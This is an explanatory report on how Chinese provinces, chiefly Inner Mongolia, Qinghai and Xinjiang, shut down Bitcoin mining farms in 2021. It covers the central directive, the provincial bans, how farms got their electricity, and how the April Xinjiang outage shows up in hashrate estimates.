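# How Chinese provinces cut power to cryptocurrency mines in 2021

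## Background: Bitcoin mining, Chinese electricity and the directive of 21 May 2021

In May and June 2021, five Chinese provinces (Inner Mongolia, Qinghai, Xinjiang, Yunnan and Sichuan) moved to close the sites that mined Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies. Inner Mongolia and Xinjiang are formally autonomous regions, which rank with provinces. Mining uses a great deal of electricity, and in several cases officials enforced the orders by having power companies disconnect the sites. A central government committee had called for a crackdown on 21 May, and Sichuan, the last of the five to act, issued its order on 18 June. China then had more Bitcoin mining than any other country, so the closures took a large part of the world's mining capacity out of use within weeks.

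### What a mining farm does

Bitcoin is a digital currency that runs without a central bank. Thousands of computers keep copies of its ledger, and about every ten minutes one of them adds a new batch of payments, called a block. Miners compete to add each block because the winner receives newly issued bitcoins and fees from the people whose payments it contains.

Miners compete by guessing. A miner combines the contents of the proposed block with an arbitrary number and puts both through a hash function, a formula that turns any input into a long number with no visible relation to it. The miner wins if the result is below a target, and otherwise changes the arbitrary number and tries again. Merlina, Garrett and Vitenberg (2024) explain in *On Replacing Cryptopuzzles with Useful Computation in Blockchain Proof-of-Work Protocols* that there is no cleverer method, since every guess has the same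 chance of success regardless of earlier guesses.

A mining farm is a site that runs many specialised computers to make such guesses. The computers use ASICs, chips that can do only one task, so an owner who loses the right to mine Bitcoin can't rent the hardware out for other computing. Even a large farm may wait a long time between wins, so most miners connect to a mining pool, a service whose servers hand out work to many farms and divide the rewards according to the computing power each contributed.

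Electricity is most of the cost of running Bitcoin mining machines. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) surveyed 49 mining firms, which together had almost half of the world's Bitcoin computing power. Electricity made up more than 80 percent of their cash operating expenses, and the median price they paid was $45 per megawatt-hour. Most of these firms' machines were in North America and the figures are from 2024, but Chinese farms in 2021 probably had a similar mix of costs.

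A machine is therefore worth running as long as it earns more than its electricity costs. Suppose a machine uses 50 joules per trillion guesses and earns 15 cents a day for each trillion guesses per second it can make. It draws 50 watts for each trillion guesses per second, or 1.2 kilowatt-hours a day, so it breaks even at $125 per megawatt-hour. Majumder (2026), in *Hashprice moderates the electricity demand response of Bitcoin miners*, found this behaviour in hourly data from Texas. Farms there ran close to full capacity until the wholesale price of power passed a threshold, which was higher when mining paid better. Above the threshold, a 10 percent rise in the power price cut the farms' consumption by about 3 percent when mining revenue was at its median, but hardly changed it when revenue was at the 75th percentile. Higher electricity prices are therefore a weak way for a government to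 close farms while Bitcoin is expensive, as it was in the spring of 2021, whereas disconnecting them works at any price.

A sudden stop also does little damage, because a mining machine has no half-finished work to lose, unlike a steelworks with hot metal in its furnaces or a computer halfway through a long calculation. Merlina and colleagues call the search "memoryless", meaning that a machine that has made a quadrillion failed guesses is no nearer to success than one that has just been switched on. Miners already restart their search about every ten minutes, because each new block from a competitor changes the puzzle.

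A mine's owner loses income when the machines stop. Some firms are paid to cut their power use. In the Cambridge Judge Business School survey, 57 percent of firms had reduced their load at some point in 2023. One of them, Riot Platforms, gave up more than 84,000 megawatt-hours during a Texas heatwave that August and received power credits and other payments in return. Chinese mines ordered to close got no such payment, but their machines could stop just as abruptly.

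### Hashrate and difficulty

Hashrate, the number of guesses miners make per second, is the standard measure of Bitcoin's computing power. The usual unit for the whole network is the exahash per second (EH/s), which is a billion billion guesses per second.

Analysts infer the network's total hashrate from the speed at which blocks arrive and the difficulty, a number that expresses how hard the puzzle currently is. Anyone can read the difficulty from the public ledger. Nobody can measure the total directly, because a farm's owner knows only how fast the farm's own machines run, and a pool can work out only what its members contribute.

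Chen and Feng (2026) set out the arithmetic in *Entropy-Based Evidence for Bitcoin's Discrete Time Mechanism*. At difficulty 1, a guess succeeds about once in 2^32 tries, or roughly 4.3 billion. At difficulty D it succeeds once in D × 2^32 tries. That product is therefore the number of guesses that an average block requires, and dividing it by the time an average block takes gives the number of guesses per second:

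hashrate = 2^32 × difficulty ÷ average seconds between blocks

With a difficulty of 19.93 trillion and an average of 600 seconds between blocks, the formula gives about 143 EH/s. If the average rose to 800 seconds at the same difficulty, the estimate would drop to 107 EH/s, and an analyst would conclude that a quarter of the machines had gone offline.

The estimate is imprecise, especially over short periods, because blocks arrive at random. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of blocks. A day has about 144 blocks, so a one-day figure is typically off by about 8 percent even if no machine starts or stops. Over 2,016 blocks the error is closer to 2 percent. A one-day dip of 10 percent may therefore be chance, but a drop of a third that lasts several days can't be.

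Bitcoin's software resets the difficulty after every 2,016 blocks, which take two weeks at ten minutes each. It multiplies the old difficulty by two weeks and divides by the time the blocks actually took. A lasting shutdown therefore slows blocks at first and then lowers the difficulty. If a third of all machines shut down at the start of a period, for example, blocks would take 15 minutes on average and the period would last three weeks. The difficulty would then fall by a third, and blocks would again come every ten minutes.

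Chen and Feng checked how well the mechanism works in practice, using about 425,000 blocks from 2016 to 2024. The average gap between blocks was 585 seconds, below the 600-second target, which they attribute to miners adding machines between difficulty resets.

### Where the farms were

Block times don't show where mining takes place. The most widely used source on location is a map of Bitcoin mining from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research centre at the University of Cambridge. Mining pools can see the IP (network) address from which each farm connects. According to the centre's *Methodology*, cooperating pools add up their members' hashrate by country, and in China by province, and send the researchers only the totals, not the addresses. The researchers then assume that the rest of the network has the same geographic distribution.

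Rauchs (2021) reported in *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* that China's share of global hashrate fell from 75.5 percent in September 2019 to 46 percent in April 2021, while the US share rose from 4.1 to 16.8 percent and Kazakhstan's from 1.4 to 8.2 percent. China's decline in share therefore began before the crackdown, but farms were not necessarily leaving. The network was growing, and the new machines may simply have gone to other countries.

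The newer number came out in July 2021, too late for reporters writing in May. In *Crypto miners pull out of China as Beijing intensifies its crypto crackdown*, Lau (2021) put China's share of the world total at 75 percent, a figure from a recent academic paper. That figure still appears in accounts of the episode.

The map is based on a sample that, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, covered 37 percent of the network until April 2020, 32 percent from then until January 2021, and 35 percent in the three months before the ban. Pools with Chinese roots dominated the sample, which could have inflated China's share. Some miners also hid their location behind virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a connection appear to come from somewhere else. One pool's data showed so much mining in the coastal province of Zhejiang that the researchers reassigned all of it to other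 provinces in proportion.

However, routing through a distant server slows a miner's connection and costs some revenue, so most miners normally had good reason to connect directly. *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries* (George, Han and Salvo, 2026) checks the Cambridge estimate for China before the ban against the hashrate that the whole network lost after it, and the two are close. The April figure may be a little low for a normal month, because a power failure in Xinjiang idled many farms for about a week that month.

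In China, mining farms clustered where electricity was cheap. George and colleagues find that Xinjiang, Sichuan, Yunnan and Inner Mongolia together had about 90 percent of the country's Bitcoin mining. Qinghai, the fifth province considered here, had part of the remainder.

The ranking of provinces by share of mining changed during the year because owners moved many machines with the seasons. In the wet season, roughly May to October, rain and meltwater fill the rivers of Sichuan and Yunnan, making hydropower abundant and cheap. In the dry months, owners trucked their machines north, mainly to Xinjiang, where coal-fired plants supplied cheap power all year and a cold climate helped with cooling. According to Rauchs, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9 percent at the start of the 2020 wet season to 61.1 percent at its peak, while Xinjiang's fell from 55.1 percent to a low of 9.6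 percent.

These swings may help to explain why the Cambridge map ranked Xinjiang first when the asset manager CoinShares had ranked Sichuan first, a discrepancy CoinDesk noted when the map first appeared. Counts taken in August and February would differ even if both were right. Xinjiang had about a quarter of the world's Bitcoin mining in the spring of 2021, before that year's move south, according to Cambridge data cited in *Bitcoin blackout* (Scharnowski and Shi, 2026).

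The yearly migration had given Chinese mine owners practice at packing up thousands of machines and restarting them far away. The crackdown began in late May, just as that year's migration was due to bring the machines to Sichuan.

### How the farms got their power

A farm could get its electricity in three ways, and the route determined whom officials had to instruct in order to cut it off.

Mining farms ordinarily bought electricity from a grid company, a state-owned firm that transmits and distributes it. State Grid, the largest, runs the main networks in Qinghai, Xinjiang and Sichuan through provincial subsidiaries. China Southern Power Grid does the same in Yunnan. Inner Mongolia is split between Inner Mongolia Power Group, which belongs to the regional government, in the west and a State Grid subsidiary in the east. Parts of Sichuan also have small local grids that grew up around county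 hydropower stations. For a farm on any of these networks, the grid company holds the supply contract and controls the meter and the switch. A mining farm also stands out in the company's consumption records because it draws a large, almost constant load day and night.

Other farms stood inside industrial parks and bought electricity from a power plant on the same site. Such plants, often coal-fired, exist mainly to supply nearby smelters and chemical works. The quickest way to cut power to a farm of this kind is to order the park's management or the plant's owner to stop supplying it.

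The third route was direct supply, in which a power station, typically a hydropower station in the mountains of Sichuan or Yunnan, sold electricity to a nearby farm without going through the grid company. In the wet season many stations can generate more than the transmission lines can carry, so the station earned money from water that would otherwise have run over the spillway, and the farm avoided the grid company's fee. This was the hardest case for the authorities, because the grid company could not cut the farm off and might have no record of it, and the station's owner had a financial reason to keep quiet. George and colleagues suggest that off-grid hydropower from Sichuan's many small dams may be one reason they could not detect a fall in the province's electricity use after the ban.

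### Energy targets

Provincial governments also had their own reason to close the farms. Since 2016 Beijing has limited each province's total energy use and its energy use per unit of economic output, a policy called "dual control". Mining farms make both limits harder to meet because they use a lot of energy but add almost nothing to output, since they employ few people and buy little locally besides power. A province close to its limits can shut farms to keep factories running.

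This pressure was rising in 2021. A new five-year plan reaffirmed the targets in March. On 3 June the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the national planning agency, gave nine provinces its most serious warning for poor performance, and George and colleagues list Qinghai, Xinjiang and Yunnan among them. All three acted against mining within the next ten days. The warning may have prompted them, but the call from the central government was also less than three weeks old, and the dates alone can't show how much each contributed.

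### The directive of 21 May 2021

That call came from the Financial Stability and Development Committee of the State Council, China's cabinet. Liu He, a vice-premier and Politburo member, chaired the committee, which coordinated financial policy. On Friday 21 May 2021 it held its 51st meeting, on priorities for the financial sector. The State Council published a summary at ten that evening, according to The Block's *China's bitcoin crackdown comment sparks USDT sell-off on OTC desks* (2021).

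The summary mentions mining in one clause. China Banking News translated the instruction as "striking against Bitcoin mining and transaction activity" and the reason given for it as "resolutely preventing the spread of individual risk to the social sphere". The official English version from China's State Council, *Vice-premier calls on preventing financial risks* (2021), omits the reason. It contains only the phrase "combat mining and trading of bitcoin", at the end of a sentence about scanning for financial risks and reforming small banks.

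The only stated reason was the financial risk that people who speculated in Bitcoin might lose their money and that their losses might spread. The summary does not mention electricity, coal or carbon in connection with Bitcoin. Later accounts often give the environment as the official reason, and George and colleagues write that China cited mining's carbon footprint. Several provincial orders and a national notice in September 2021 did cite it, but the text of 21 May did not.

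Energy may still have been part of the thinking. Five days after the meeting, Fortune's *What helped spur China's crypto crackdown* (2021) cited an unnamed participant in high-level government meetings on the subject. According to this person, officials had concluded that mining farms were driving up demand for coal in some areas, and that coal producers had responded by reopening idle mines without permission, causing more fatal accidents. The account rests on this one source, but it fits what the provinces did afterwards, which was mostly to treat cryptocurrency mining as an energy problem.

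The clause also gave officials no instructions for carrying it out. It set no deadline, named no method, penalty or responsible agency, and did not define mining. The Block pointed out at the time that comments from such a meeting are not a regulation, and that someone would still have to write concrete rules and decide which agency would lead. In 2017, for example, the central bank and six other bodies had jointly issued China's ban on fundraising through new cryptocurrencies. The 2021 clause was new because it came from a higher-ranking body. The State Council had never before singled out mining, according to the South China Morning Post's *China to crack down on mining of cryptocurrencies*.

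Some mining businesses cut back as a precaution, without waiting for rules. Lau reported that within three days the exchange Huobi had suspended its service running machines for customers in China, and the mining company HashCow had stopped buying new machines. The founder of BTC.TOP, a mining pool that was closing its machine brokerage to mainland customers, wrote that no government agency had yet required anything of the business. Most large operators said nothing publicly and kept running, and nobody had yet cut their power.

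### From the State Council to the power switch

Short instructions of this kind are normal in China's system of government. The centre states an aim, and lower levels turn it into orders that suit their own circumstances. Central agencies did this for the financial half of the clause. The People's Bank of China's *The PBC had a regulatory talk with banks and payment institutions* records that the central bank called in several large banks and the payment company Alipay over cryptocurrency trading, and cites the committee's 51st meeting as part of its authority for doing so.

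No central agency issued detailed rules on mining until the NDRC-led notice of September 2021, so the provinces had to carry out the May directive without them. A provincial government could act in its own name or leave the matter to its development and reform commission, the NDRC's provincial counterpart, which approves investment projects and is responsible for the energy targets. Most provinces also have an energy bureau that oversees power stations and the electricity supply. These agencies pass orders to the grid company and to their counterparts in prefectures and counties, whose staff know where the mining farms are.

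State Grid and China Southern Power Grid belong mainly to the central state, so a provincial government can't direct them as an owner would, but it can decide who gets electricity. In a shortage, provincial officials list the factories that must cut back first, and the grid company's local branches carry out the cuts. Provinces could use the same procedure to stop the supply to mining farms, without any new law or equipment. Western Inner Mongolia was the only place where the government that gave the order also owned the grid.

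The directive did not specify how much time farms had, whether the ban covered every farm or only some, or who was to cut the power. Each province decided these points for itself, and their rules differed. Inner Mongolia had been closing farms since before the committee met, and it was the first to publish draft measures, on 25 May, four days after the meeting.

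## Inner Mongolia and Qinghai: province-wide bans issued as energy policy

On 9 March 2021, more than ten weeks before the committee in Beijing met, Inner Mongolia ordered its mining farms to close. Qinghai issued its ban on 9 June, 19 days after the meeting. Each ban applied to every mining farm in the province. The bans came from agencies that manage industry and energy, not from financial regulators.

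Inner Mongolia mattered far more to Bitcoin than Qinghai did. It has plenty of coal and a cold, dry climate that helps cool the machines. In April 2020 it had 8.1 percent of the world's Bitcoin mining, according to Cambridge estimates in Caixin Global's *Bitcoin Mining's Days Are Numbered in One China Province* (2021). China Daily's *Inner Mongolia shutters cryptocurrency mining operations* (2021) reports that Bitmain, which makes mining machines, once ran 25,000 of them in the city of Ordos, with about 4 percent of the network's computing power.

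### Inner Mongolia before the directive

The regional government had once subsidised coal-fired electricity. In September 2019 it began to examine mining companies and warned that it would close any that did not qualify, the news site Forkast reported. To qualify, a company had to accept government supervision and keep its energy use at a level officials thought reasonable.

Inspectors visited more than 30 companies that called themselves big-data or cloud-computing businesses and found that 21 were mining farms. On 24 August 2020 Inner Mongolia's industry department told the regional government's grid company, Inner Mongolia Power Group, to bar those 21 from the market where large users buy electricity at a discount. CoinDesk, which obtained the document, found two Bitmain subsidiaries and a branch of the state-owned phone company China Telecom on the list.

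This order raised the price of the farms' electricity but did not cut off their supply. Kevin Pan, chief executive of the mining pool Poolin, expected the farms to pay about 0.1 yuan more per kilowatt-hour than their existing 0.26 to 0.28 yuan, a rise of more than a third, to as much as $54 per megawatt-hour. The machine in the earlier example breaks even at $125 per megawatt-hour, so its owner would have kept it running. China Daily later wrote that the authorities had told 21 companies to suspend work. If these were the same 21, the report overstates what the August order did.

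Inner Mongolia was missing its energy targets, and the NDRC criticised its performance in 2019. In its energy-saving plan for 2021 to 2025, *内蒙古自治区“十四五”节能规划* (2022), the regional government admitted that energy use per unit of output had risen between 2016 and 2020 when it should have fallen. All 12 of the region's prefectures had missed their targets.

On 25 February 2021, Inner Mongolia's development and reform commission published draft measures for the next five years, titled *关于确保完成“十四五”能耗双控目标任务若干保障措施* (roughly, "safeguard measures for meeting the dual-control targets"). The draft set a 2021 target of cutting energy use per unit of output by 3 percent. It limited growth in total energy use that year to about 1.9 percent, or 5 million tonnes of standard coal, a unit that expresses all types of energy as an equivalent weight of coal.

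Most of the draft concerns heavy industry. In one item, the commission stopped approving new steel, cement and aluminium capacity and prohibited new mining farms. It also put existing farms on a list of "backward and excess" capacity, with a deadline for each industry. Steelmakers had until the end of 2023 to retire their smaller furnaces. Producers of coke, ferroalloys and calcium carbide had until the end of 2022, and makers of graphite electrodes until the end of 2021. Mining farms had until the end of April 2021, about nine weeks away. The other deadlines held only "in principle" and mostly covered small or old equipment, which some owners could replace with new plant. The mining deadline applied to farms of every size, without exceptions, and gave owners no right to rebuild.

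The regional commission went further than the national one. In April 2019 the NDRC had proposed putting mining on its list of industries to eliminate, but it dropped the entry from the final version, according to Caixin Global. Jiang Zhuoer, the founder of BTC.TOP, told the outlet that Inner Mongolia's ban would have no significant effect because experienced miners preferred Xinjiang.

The commission issued the final text on 9 March, jointly with the region's industry department and energy bureau. SMM's *Notice of Inner Mongolia Autonomous Region on Several Safeguard Measures* (2021) contains a full English translation. The three agencies had made some changes since February, such as exempting certain soda-ash projects, but left the lines on mining unchanged.

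Press reports differ on the deadline. China Daily's *Inner Mongolia to shut down cryptocurrency mining projects in April* (2021) has "in April" in its headline and "by April" in its first sentence. The notice set the deadline as "before the end of April 2021", so farms could still run for most of that month.

The notice also gave local officials a reason to comply. The agencies planned to divide the region's energy allowance among prefectures and counties, and they made the head of each prefecture's government answerable for staying within it. A prefecture could use the energy it freed by closing outdated capacity for new projects, so it could close a mining farm and give the farm's energy to a factory.

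Forkast reported that farms were moving machines to Sichuan before the deadline, and The Block's *Some bitcoin miners in Xinjiang ordered to shut down* (2021) dates the first departures to early March. On 8 April, three weeks before the deadline, China Daily described the closures as complete, but it cited only the March notice.

The commission evidently believed in May that some farms were still running. In the week that ended with the committee's meeting, it opened a hotline for the public to report them. According to Tang's *China's cryptocurrency crackdown sees Inner Mongolia call on public*, it wanted reports of mining companies, landlords who housed mining, anyone who used electricity illegally, and miners who posed as data centres to get cheaper land and power and lower taxes.

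### The eight draft measures of 25 May

Four days after the directive, the commission published eight more measures and invited comments until 1 June. It cited the committee's demand and promised heavier punishment, CoinDesk reported. In March the agencies had told mining farms to close but had not specified a penalty for keeping one open, so the new draft added penalties. The table below follows the translation in The Block's *China's Inner Mongolia set to impose eight measures on crypto mining ban*, with details from Caixin Global's *Walls Close In on Cryptocurrency Miners in Inner Mongolia* (2021).

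| | Who | For what | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Industrial parks, data centres, power plants | Giving mining farms premises or electricity | Closer supervision under the energy conservation and electric power laws; punishment under state and Communist Party rules for hiding a farm, closing it late or vetting tenants poorly |
| 2 | Big-data and cloud-computing companies | Mining | Loss of preferential policies and of access to the regional electricity market |
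| 3 | Telecom and internet companies | Mining | Loss of telecom licence |
| 4 | Internet cafés | Mining | Closure until they correct the fault |
| 5 | Suppliers or users of unapproved electricity (translations differ) | Supplying or using it for mining | Referral for criminal prosecution |
| 6 | Anyone | Laundering money through virtual currency | Referral for criminal prosecution |
| 7 | Anyone | Raising funds through virtual currency | Action under the rules on illegal fundraising |
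| 8 | Mining companies and their staff; officials who help them | Mining, or protecting it | A national blacklist for companies and staff; party discipline for officials |

Three of the measures concern electricity. The rule for parks, data centres and power plants applies to anyone who supplies power to a mine, including a plant that sells to a mining farm on its own site. The rule for cloud companies generalises the August 2020 order against 21 mining farms. A company caught mining could still buy electricity, but not at the discounted market price.

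The third is the rule on electricity that reaches a mining farm outside the normal approvals. Sources differ on whom it targets. In The Block's translation, it threatens people who privately supply energy to miners without permission, so the owner of a small power station could face prosecution. Caixin Global describes it as aimed at people who use electricity for mining without permission, in which case the miner could be prosecuted.

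People on the blacklist can lose access to banking and to air and train tickets, according to The Block. Forkast's *Inner Mongolia takes steppes to tighten crypto mining ban* also lists limits on buying property and registering a business. Unlike the loss of a cheap power contract, these penalties would still apply to a mine's owner who left the region.

It is unclear whether the commission ever adopted the eight measures or left them as a draft. Forkast expected the text to survive consultation unchanged, and The Block expected it to take effect afterwards. Later coverage mentions closures but no final version. The regional government's energy-saving plan of February 2022 still promised to strengthen punishment for mining and set up permanent monitoring, but it did not mention the eight measures. The ban itself did not depend on them, because the March notice was in force throughout.

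### Qinghai's notice of 9 June

Qinghai's Department of Industry and Information Technology issued the province's ban. One report dates it to 8 June, but *Qinghai Province Orders Closure of All Cryptocurrency Mines* (Han, 2021), CoinDesk and The Block all date it to Wednesday 9 June.

The department prohibited local authorities from approving new mining projects and ordered all existing ones to close, according to a summary by CoinDesk. It barred every company from providing mining farms with premises or electricity. It also promised to punish farms that posed as big-data or supercomputing centres, and announced follow-up visits to randomly chosen companies, which were to have their paperwork ready. Local authorities had to report progress to the province's energy-saving office by 20 June.

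That date, 11 days after the notice, was a deadline for officials. CoinDesk's summary gives no shutdown deadline for the farms. On the day the notice was issued, officials in neighbouring Xinjiang gave farms in the Zhundong industrial park only hours to shut down.

Qinghai had little mining to shut down. The province had 0.26 percent of global hashrate in April 2020, according to Cambridge data in The Block. If its share was the same in June 2021, when the network ran at about 150 EH/s, Qinghai's mines contributed roughly 0.4 EH/s.

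Qinghai's mines also ran partly on renewable power. About 60 percent of the province's generating capacity was renewable, and a mine owner quoted in Sixth Tone's *China's Crypto Crackdown Spreads to Qinghai and Xinjiang* said that most of the power came from solar and wind by day, and from wind and coal by night. The department made no exception for mines that used clean electricity.

### Making suppliers liable

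Both provinces aimed their rules at miners and the businesses they depend on, such as power plants and industrial parks. A mining company can truck its machines elsewhere and start again under a new name, but these businesses can't move, and they need the government's goodwill for licences, land and grid access. A mining farm is usually a small part of their trade, so even a modest risk of punishment can outweigh the income from keeping it as a customer.

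Suppliers can also see on the meter what inspectors can't, such as the steady load of a mine whose owner calls it a cloud-computing company. Inner Mongolia's inspectors had needed months of site visits to find 21 disguised farms. If the park's managers are liable for a hidden mine, they have a reason to look for it.

Cutting power works less well when the supplier wants to keep the mine as a customer, and local governments that own industrial parks may share in the income. Inner Mongolia's commission seems to have foreseen this, since it proposed in its draft to penalize parks that concealed mines and officials who protected them.

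In September 2021, almost five months after the deadline, the commission's branch in the city of Bayannur found a mining farm in a government-run technology park. It seized 10,100 machines, according to Cryptonewz's *Inner Mongolia Seizes 10,100 Mining Rigs From Government Tech Park* (2021). Such parks offer low rents and taxes to attract favoured industries, so the farm may have been receiving public support while the region was trying to shut such farms down.

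### Evidence that farms lost power

With the Bayannur case, officials in Inner Mongolia had closed 45 farms, according to a report by the state news agency Xinhua that Cryptonewz cites. Forkast put the total at 49 in mid-2022. The slower pace could mean that few farms were left or that officials were no longer looking as hard. The 45 closures were to save 6.58 billion kilowatt-hours a year. That is an average load of about 17 megawatts per farm, so the count probably covers mainly large sites and leaves out small ones.

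None of these reports describes a power cut, so it is unclear whether the grid company disconnected the farms, their owners switched off and left, or officials removed the machines, as they did in Bayannur. The only documented instruction to Inner Mongolia Power Group about mining farms is the August 2020 order on discounts, which left them connected. The government owns the grid in the west of the region, so it could easily have disconnected farms there, and it may well have done so. Inner Mongolia is evidence that a province can close large farms over several months, but it doesn't show that a province can close them quickly by cutting their power.

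Only the order is documented for Qinghai. No report names a farm that closed or a power company that cut one off, and the results of the progress reports due on 20 June are not public. Bitcoin's block times can't show whether Qinghai's mines shut down either, because the province's entire share of the hashrate is much smaller than the random error in the hashrate estimate.

### Energy targets or financial risk

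Energy targets led Inner Mongolia to ban mining independently of the directive. The commission published its draft 12 weeks before the committee met. Both the draft and the March notice treat mining as another industry that uses too much energy, and neither mentions speculation or financial risk.

The savings were also large relative to the region's energy targets for 2021. Xinhua equated the 6.58 billion kilowatt-hours with 2 million tonnes of coal. If these are tonnes of standard coal, the savings equal about 40 percent of the 5 million tonnes by which the region's energy use could grow that year, and almost 0.8 percent of its total energy use. Since mining adds almost nothing to output, closing the farms would have lowered energy use per unit of output by about the same percentage, or about a quarter of the 3 percent target. The actual effect in 2021 was smaller because the farms ran for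 part of the year.

According to the 2022 plan, six heavy industries had raised their annual energy use by 75 million tonnes of standard coal between 2015 and 2020, so mining had not caused the region's energy problem. Closing steelworks or chemical plants would have eliminated far more jobs and tax revenue than closing mining farms, which probably explains why the farms got nine weeks while steelmakers got almost three years.

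Financial policy had more influence on the measures of 25 May. The commission cited the committee's demand, and its rules on money laundering and fundraising have nothing to do with electricity. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing, 27 May 2021* (2021) similarly distinguishes the region's hope of meeting its energy targets from Vice-Premier Liu He's instruction, which was about economic stability. The directive seems to have led the commission to increase the penalties for its existing ban.

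Qinghai's ban is harder to attribute to energy policy alone, because its industry department cited both Beijing's campaign against polluting, energy-hungry industries and the committee's demand for financial stability. The province was under pressure over energy. Sixth Tone reports that in May the central government reprimanded Qinghai, Xinjiang and five other regions for failing to control energy use per unit of output in the first quarter. The NDRC's more serious warning of 3 June came six days before the ban.

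But closing the farms could do little to help Qinghai meet its energy targets. Caixin Global put the whole Bitcoin network's consumption at 128.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year in March 2021. If Qinghai's share was still 0.26 percent, its farms used about 0.3 billion kilowatt-hours a year, a twentieth of what Inner Mongolia expected to save. Qinghai had also had energy targets since 2016 without banning mining, and it acted only after the committee's statement. With so few farms, the province could show obedience to Beijing while giving up almost nothing, and that may have been a stronger motive than saving electricity.

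## Xinjiang: an accidental outage in April and an ordered shutdown in June

Cryptocurrency mining farms in Xinjiang lost power twice in the spring of 2021. In April, an accident in a coal mine led to safety inspections at power stations, and most of the region's farms lost power for about a week. On 9 June, officials ordered every farm in one large industrial park to shut down by that afternoon. Nobody intended the April outage to stop cryptocurrency mining, so it shows how fast computing power falls when farms lose electricity and provides a baseline for the June order.

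Both events began in Changji, a prefecture in northern Xinjiang that lies on either side of the regional capital, Urumqi.

### The April outage

On 10 April, water flooded a coal mine in Hutubi, a county in Changji, and trapped 21 workers. Coal mines in Shanxi and Guizhou provinces also had serious accidents that month. On 15 April, the local government announced extensive safety inspections, and several power plants closed temporarily, according to Scharnowski and Shi. The cryptocurrency farms lost power on 16 April.

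Accounts differ on how the inspections cut off the farms. Tully (2021), in *How much Bitcoin comes from dirty coal?*, writes that the authorities stopped coal production and the power stations ran out of fuel. In CoinDesk's *How Accidents in Chinese Coal Mines Are Affecting Bitcoin Mining* (2021), an investor with machines in one of the affected regions blames "a massive explosion under the plants". According to The Block's *China coal mine accidents may be behind bitcoin's hash rate drop* (2021), coal-fired power stations cut off large data centres while they checked their own safety.

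The timing fits The Block's account best. Power stations keep coal in stock, so a halt at the coal mines would normally take days to affect the power stations' customers, but the farms stopped within about a day of the government's announcement. If The Block is right, the power stations disconnected the farms deliberately, although the farms had no safety problems of their own.

A farm owner who also ran a cryptocurrency exchange wrote on 16 April that almost all big data centres in Xinjiang were down and would probably restart in about a week. Power began to return on 22 April as inspectors finished one area after another, according to The Block's *Bitcoin's hash rate set to regain loss as Xinjiang miners gradually resume* (2021). The idle farms had been missing out on roughly 180 new bitcoins a day, then worth about $10 million, out of the 900 issued.

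### Measuring the fall

Scharnowski and Shi used block times to estimate the hashrate in each three-hour window of April. In each of the two weeks before the outage, the estimates averaged about 170 EH/s. From 16 to 22 April they averaged 130 EH/s, a fall of 24 percent. The average for the following week did not differ significantly from the level before the outage.

A single three-hour estimate is unreliable because only about 18 blocks arrive in that time, so the typical error is close to 25 percent. About 1,000 blocks arrive in a week, which reduces the error to around 3 percent. Chance can't explain a 24 percent difference between weekly averages, but the true fall could have been several percentage points larger or smaller.

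The finding that the hashrate recovered is similarly imprecise. The test would probably have missed a loss of 10 EH/s that persisted through the week after the outage. The rise at the end of the outage was also statistically weaker than the fall at the start, as expected if farms restarted in stages. *Bitcoin Hashrate Rebounds as Xinjiang Miners Come Back Online* (2021) reported on 27 April that the farms were running again, so any lasting loss was probably small.

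Scharnowski and Shi also examined how the outage affected Bitcoin users. They compared Bitcoin with Ada, a cryptocurrency that needs almost no electricity because its software picks who adds each block partly by how many coins they have pledged. A change that was much larger for Bitcoin than for Ada probably came from the outage rather than general market turbulence.

Bitcoin's fees rose by about 127 percent relative to the value of the payments. The queue of unconfirmed payments grew from around 60,000 to a peak of 218,000 and took several days to clear. Bitcoin's price also became more volatile, but it did not fall significantly more than Ada's. Miners as a group earned $118 million less in newly issued bitcoins than in the previous week, but $44 million more in fees. Farms outside Xinjiang gained from the outage because they collected higher fees and were as likely as before to win each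 block.

### Why some estimates were higher

The best-known figure from the time, 35 percent, came from Alex de Vries, an economist who runs Digiconomist, a website that tracks Bitcoin's energy use. Tully published it on 20 April, when the farms had been down for only four days, and Elon Musk repeated it on Twitter in May.

Tully does not explain how de Vries calculated the number, but it was probably so high mainly because it covered a short period. Miners found only about 200 blocks over the weekend of 17 and 18 April. An estimate from so few blocks is typically off by about 7 percent, and anyone looking for the lowest point will tend to pick a stretch when some miners were offline and the rest were unlucky.

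The data company Glassnode made a larger error of this kind in *The Week On-chain (Week 16, 2021)* (2021), which reported that the hashrate fell 44 percent, from 203 to 114 EH/s. The starting figure is far above the 170 EH/s that Scharnowski and Shi found for the preceding weeks, so Glassnode was comparing a period when blocks happened to come quickly with one when they happened to come slowly. On 20 April it added that miners who knew about the incident estimated the drop at 20 to 25 percent, and it attributed the difference to random variation in block times.

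De Vries's figure also matched what people already believed. That spring, Fortune cited Cambridge estimates that Xinjiang had nearly 36 percent of the world's mining. De Vries told Tully that the outage confirmed earlier estimates of about a third, but those estimates were already out of date.

Part of the gap may be real. The 24 percent figure is a seven-day average that includes 22 April, when some farms were already restarting, so the low point was probably deeper. A deeper low point may also explain the 34 percent reported in *Proof-of-work consensus under exogenous distress* (Stinner and Tyrell, 2022). The paper covers a two-week period, and an average fall of that size over two weeks is hard to reconcile with farms restarting after one.

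Scharnowski and Shi report that blocks took 16.4 minutes on average during the outage. By the same measure, they took 11.7 minutes in the first week of April, before the outage. The increase implies that hashrate fell by about 29 percent. Comparing 16.4 minutes with the ten-minute target would give a fall of 39 percent, but that overstates the drop because the figure is an average of hourly averages. An hour with one very slow block counts as much as an hour with eight quick ones, which pushes the average above ten minutes even in normal conditions.

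Data from mining pools support the lower estimates. CoinDesk added up the hashrate that pools reported on 16 April and got 128 EH/s, 22 percent below the network's seven-day average of 165 EH/s. The Block estimated that hashrate fell by around 20 percent over the week.

### From hashrate to megawatts

To check whether their result was plausible, Scharnowski and Shi converted the lost hashrate into electricity. They assumed that a typical machine made 20 trillion guesses per second for each kilowatt it drew. A loss of 40 EH/s, which is 40 million trillion guesses per second, therefore corresponds to 2 million kilowatts, or 2,000 megawatts.

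How much power the farms lost depends on how old their machines were. Scharnowski and Shi give two examples made by Bitmain. The Antminer S15 makes 17.5 trillion guesses per second per kilowatt, and the newer S17 Pro makes 25.3 trillion. The farms would have lost about 2,300 megawatts if every idle machine had been an S15, or about 1,600 if all had been S17 Pros. These figures leave out fans and other cooling equipment, so the farms' total demand was somewhat higher.

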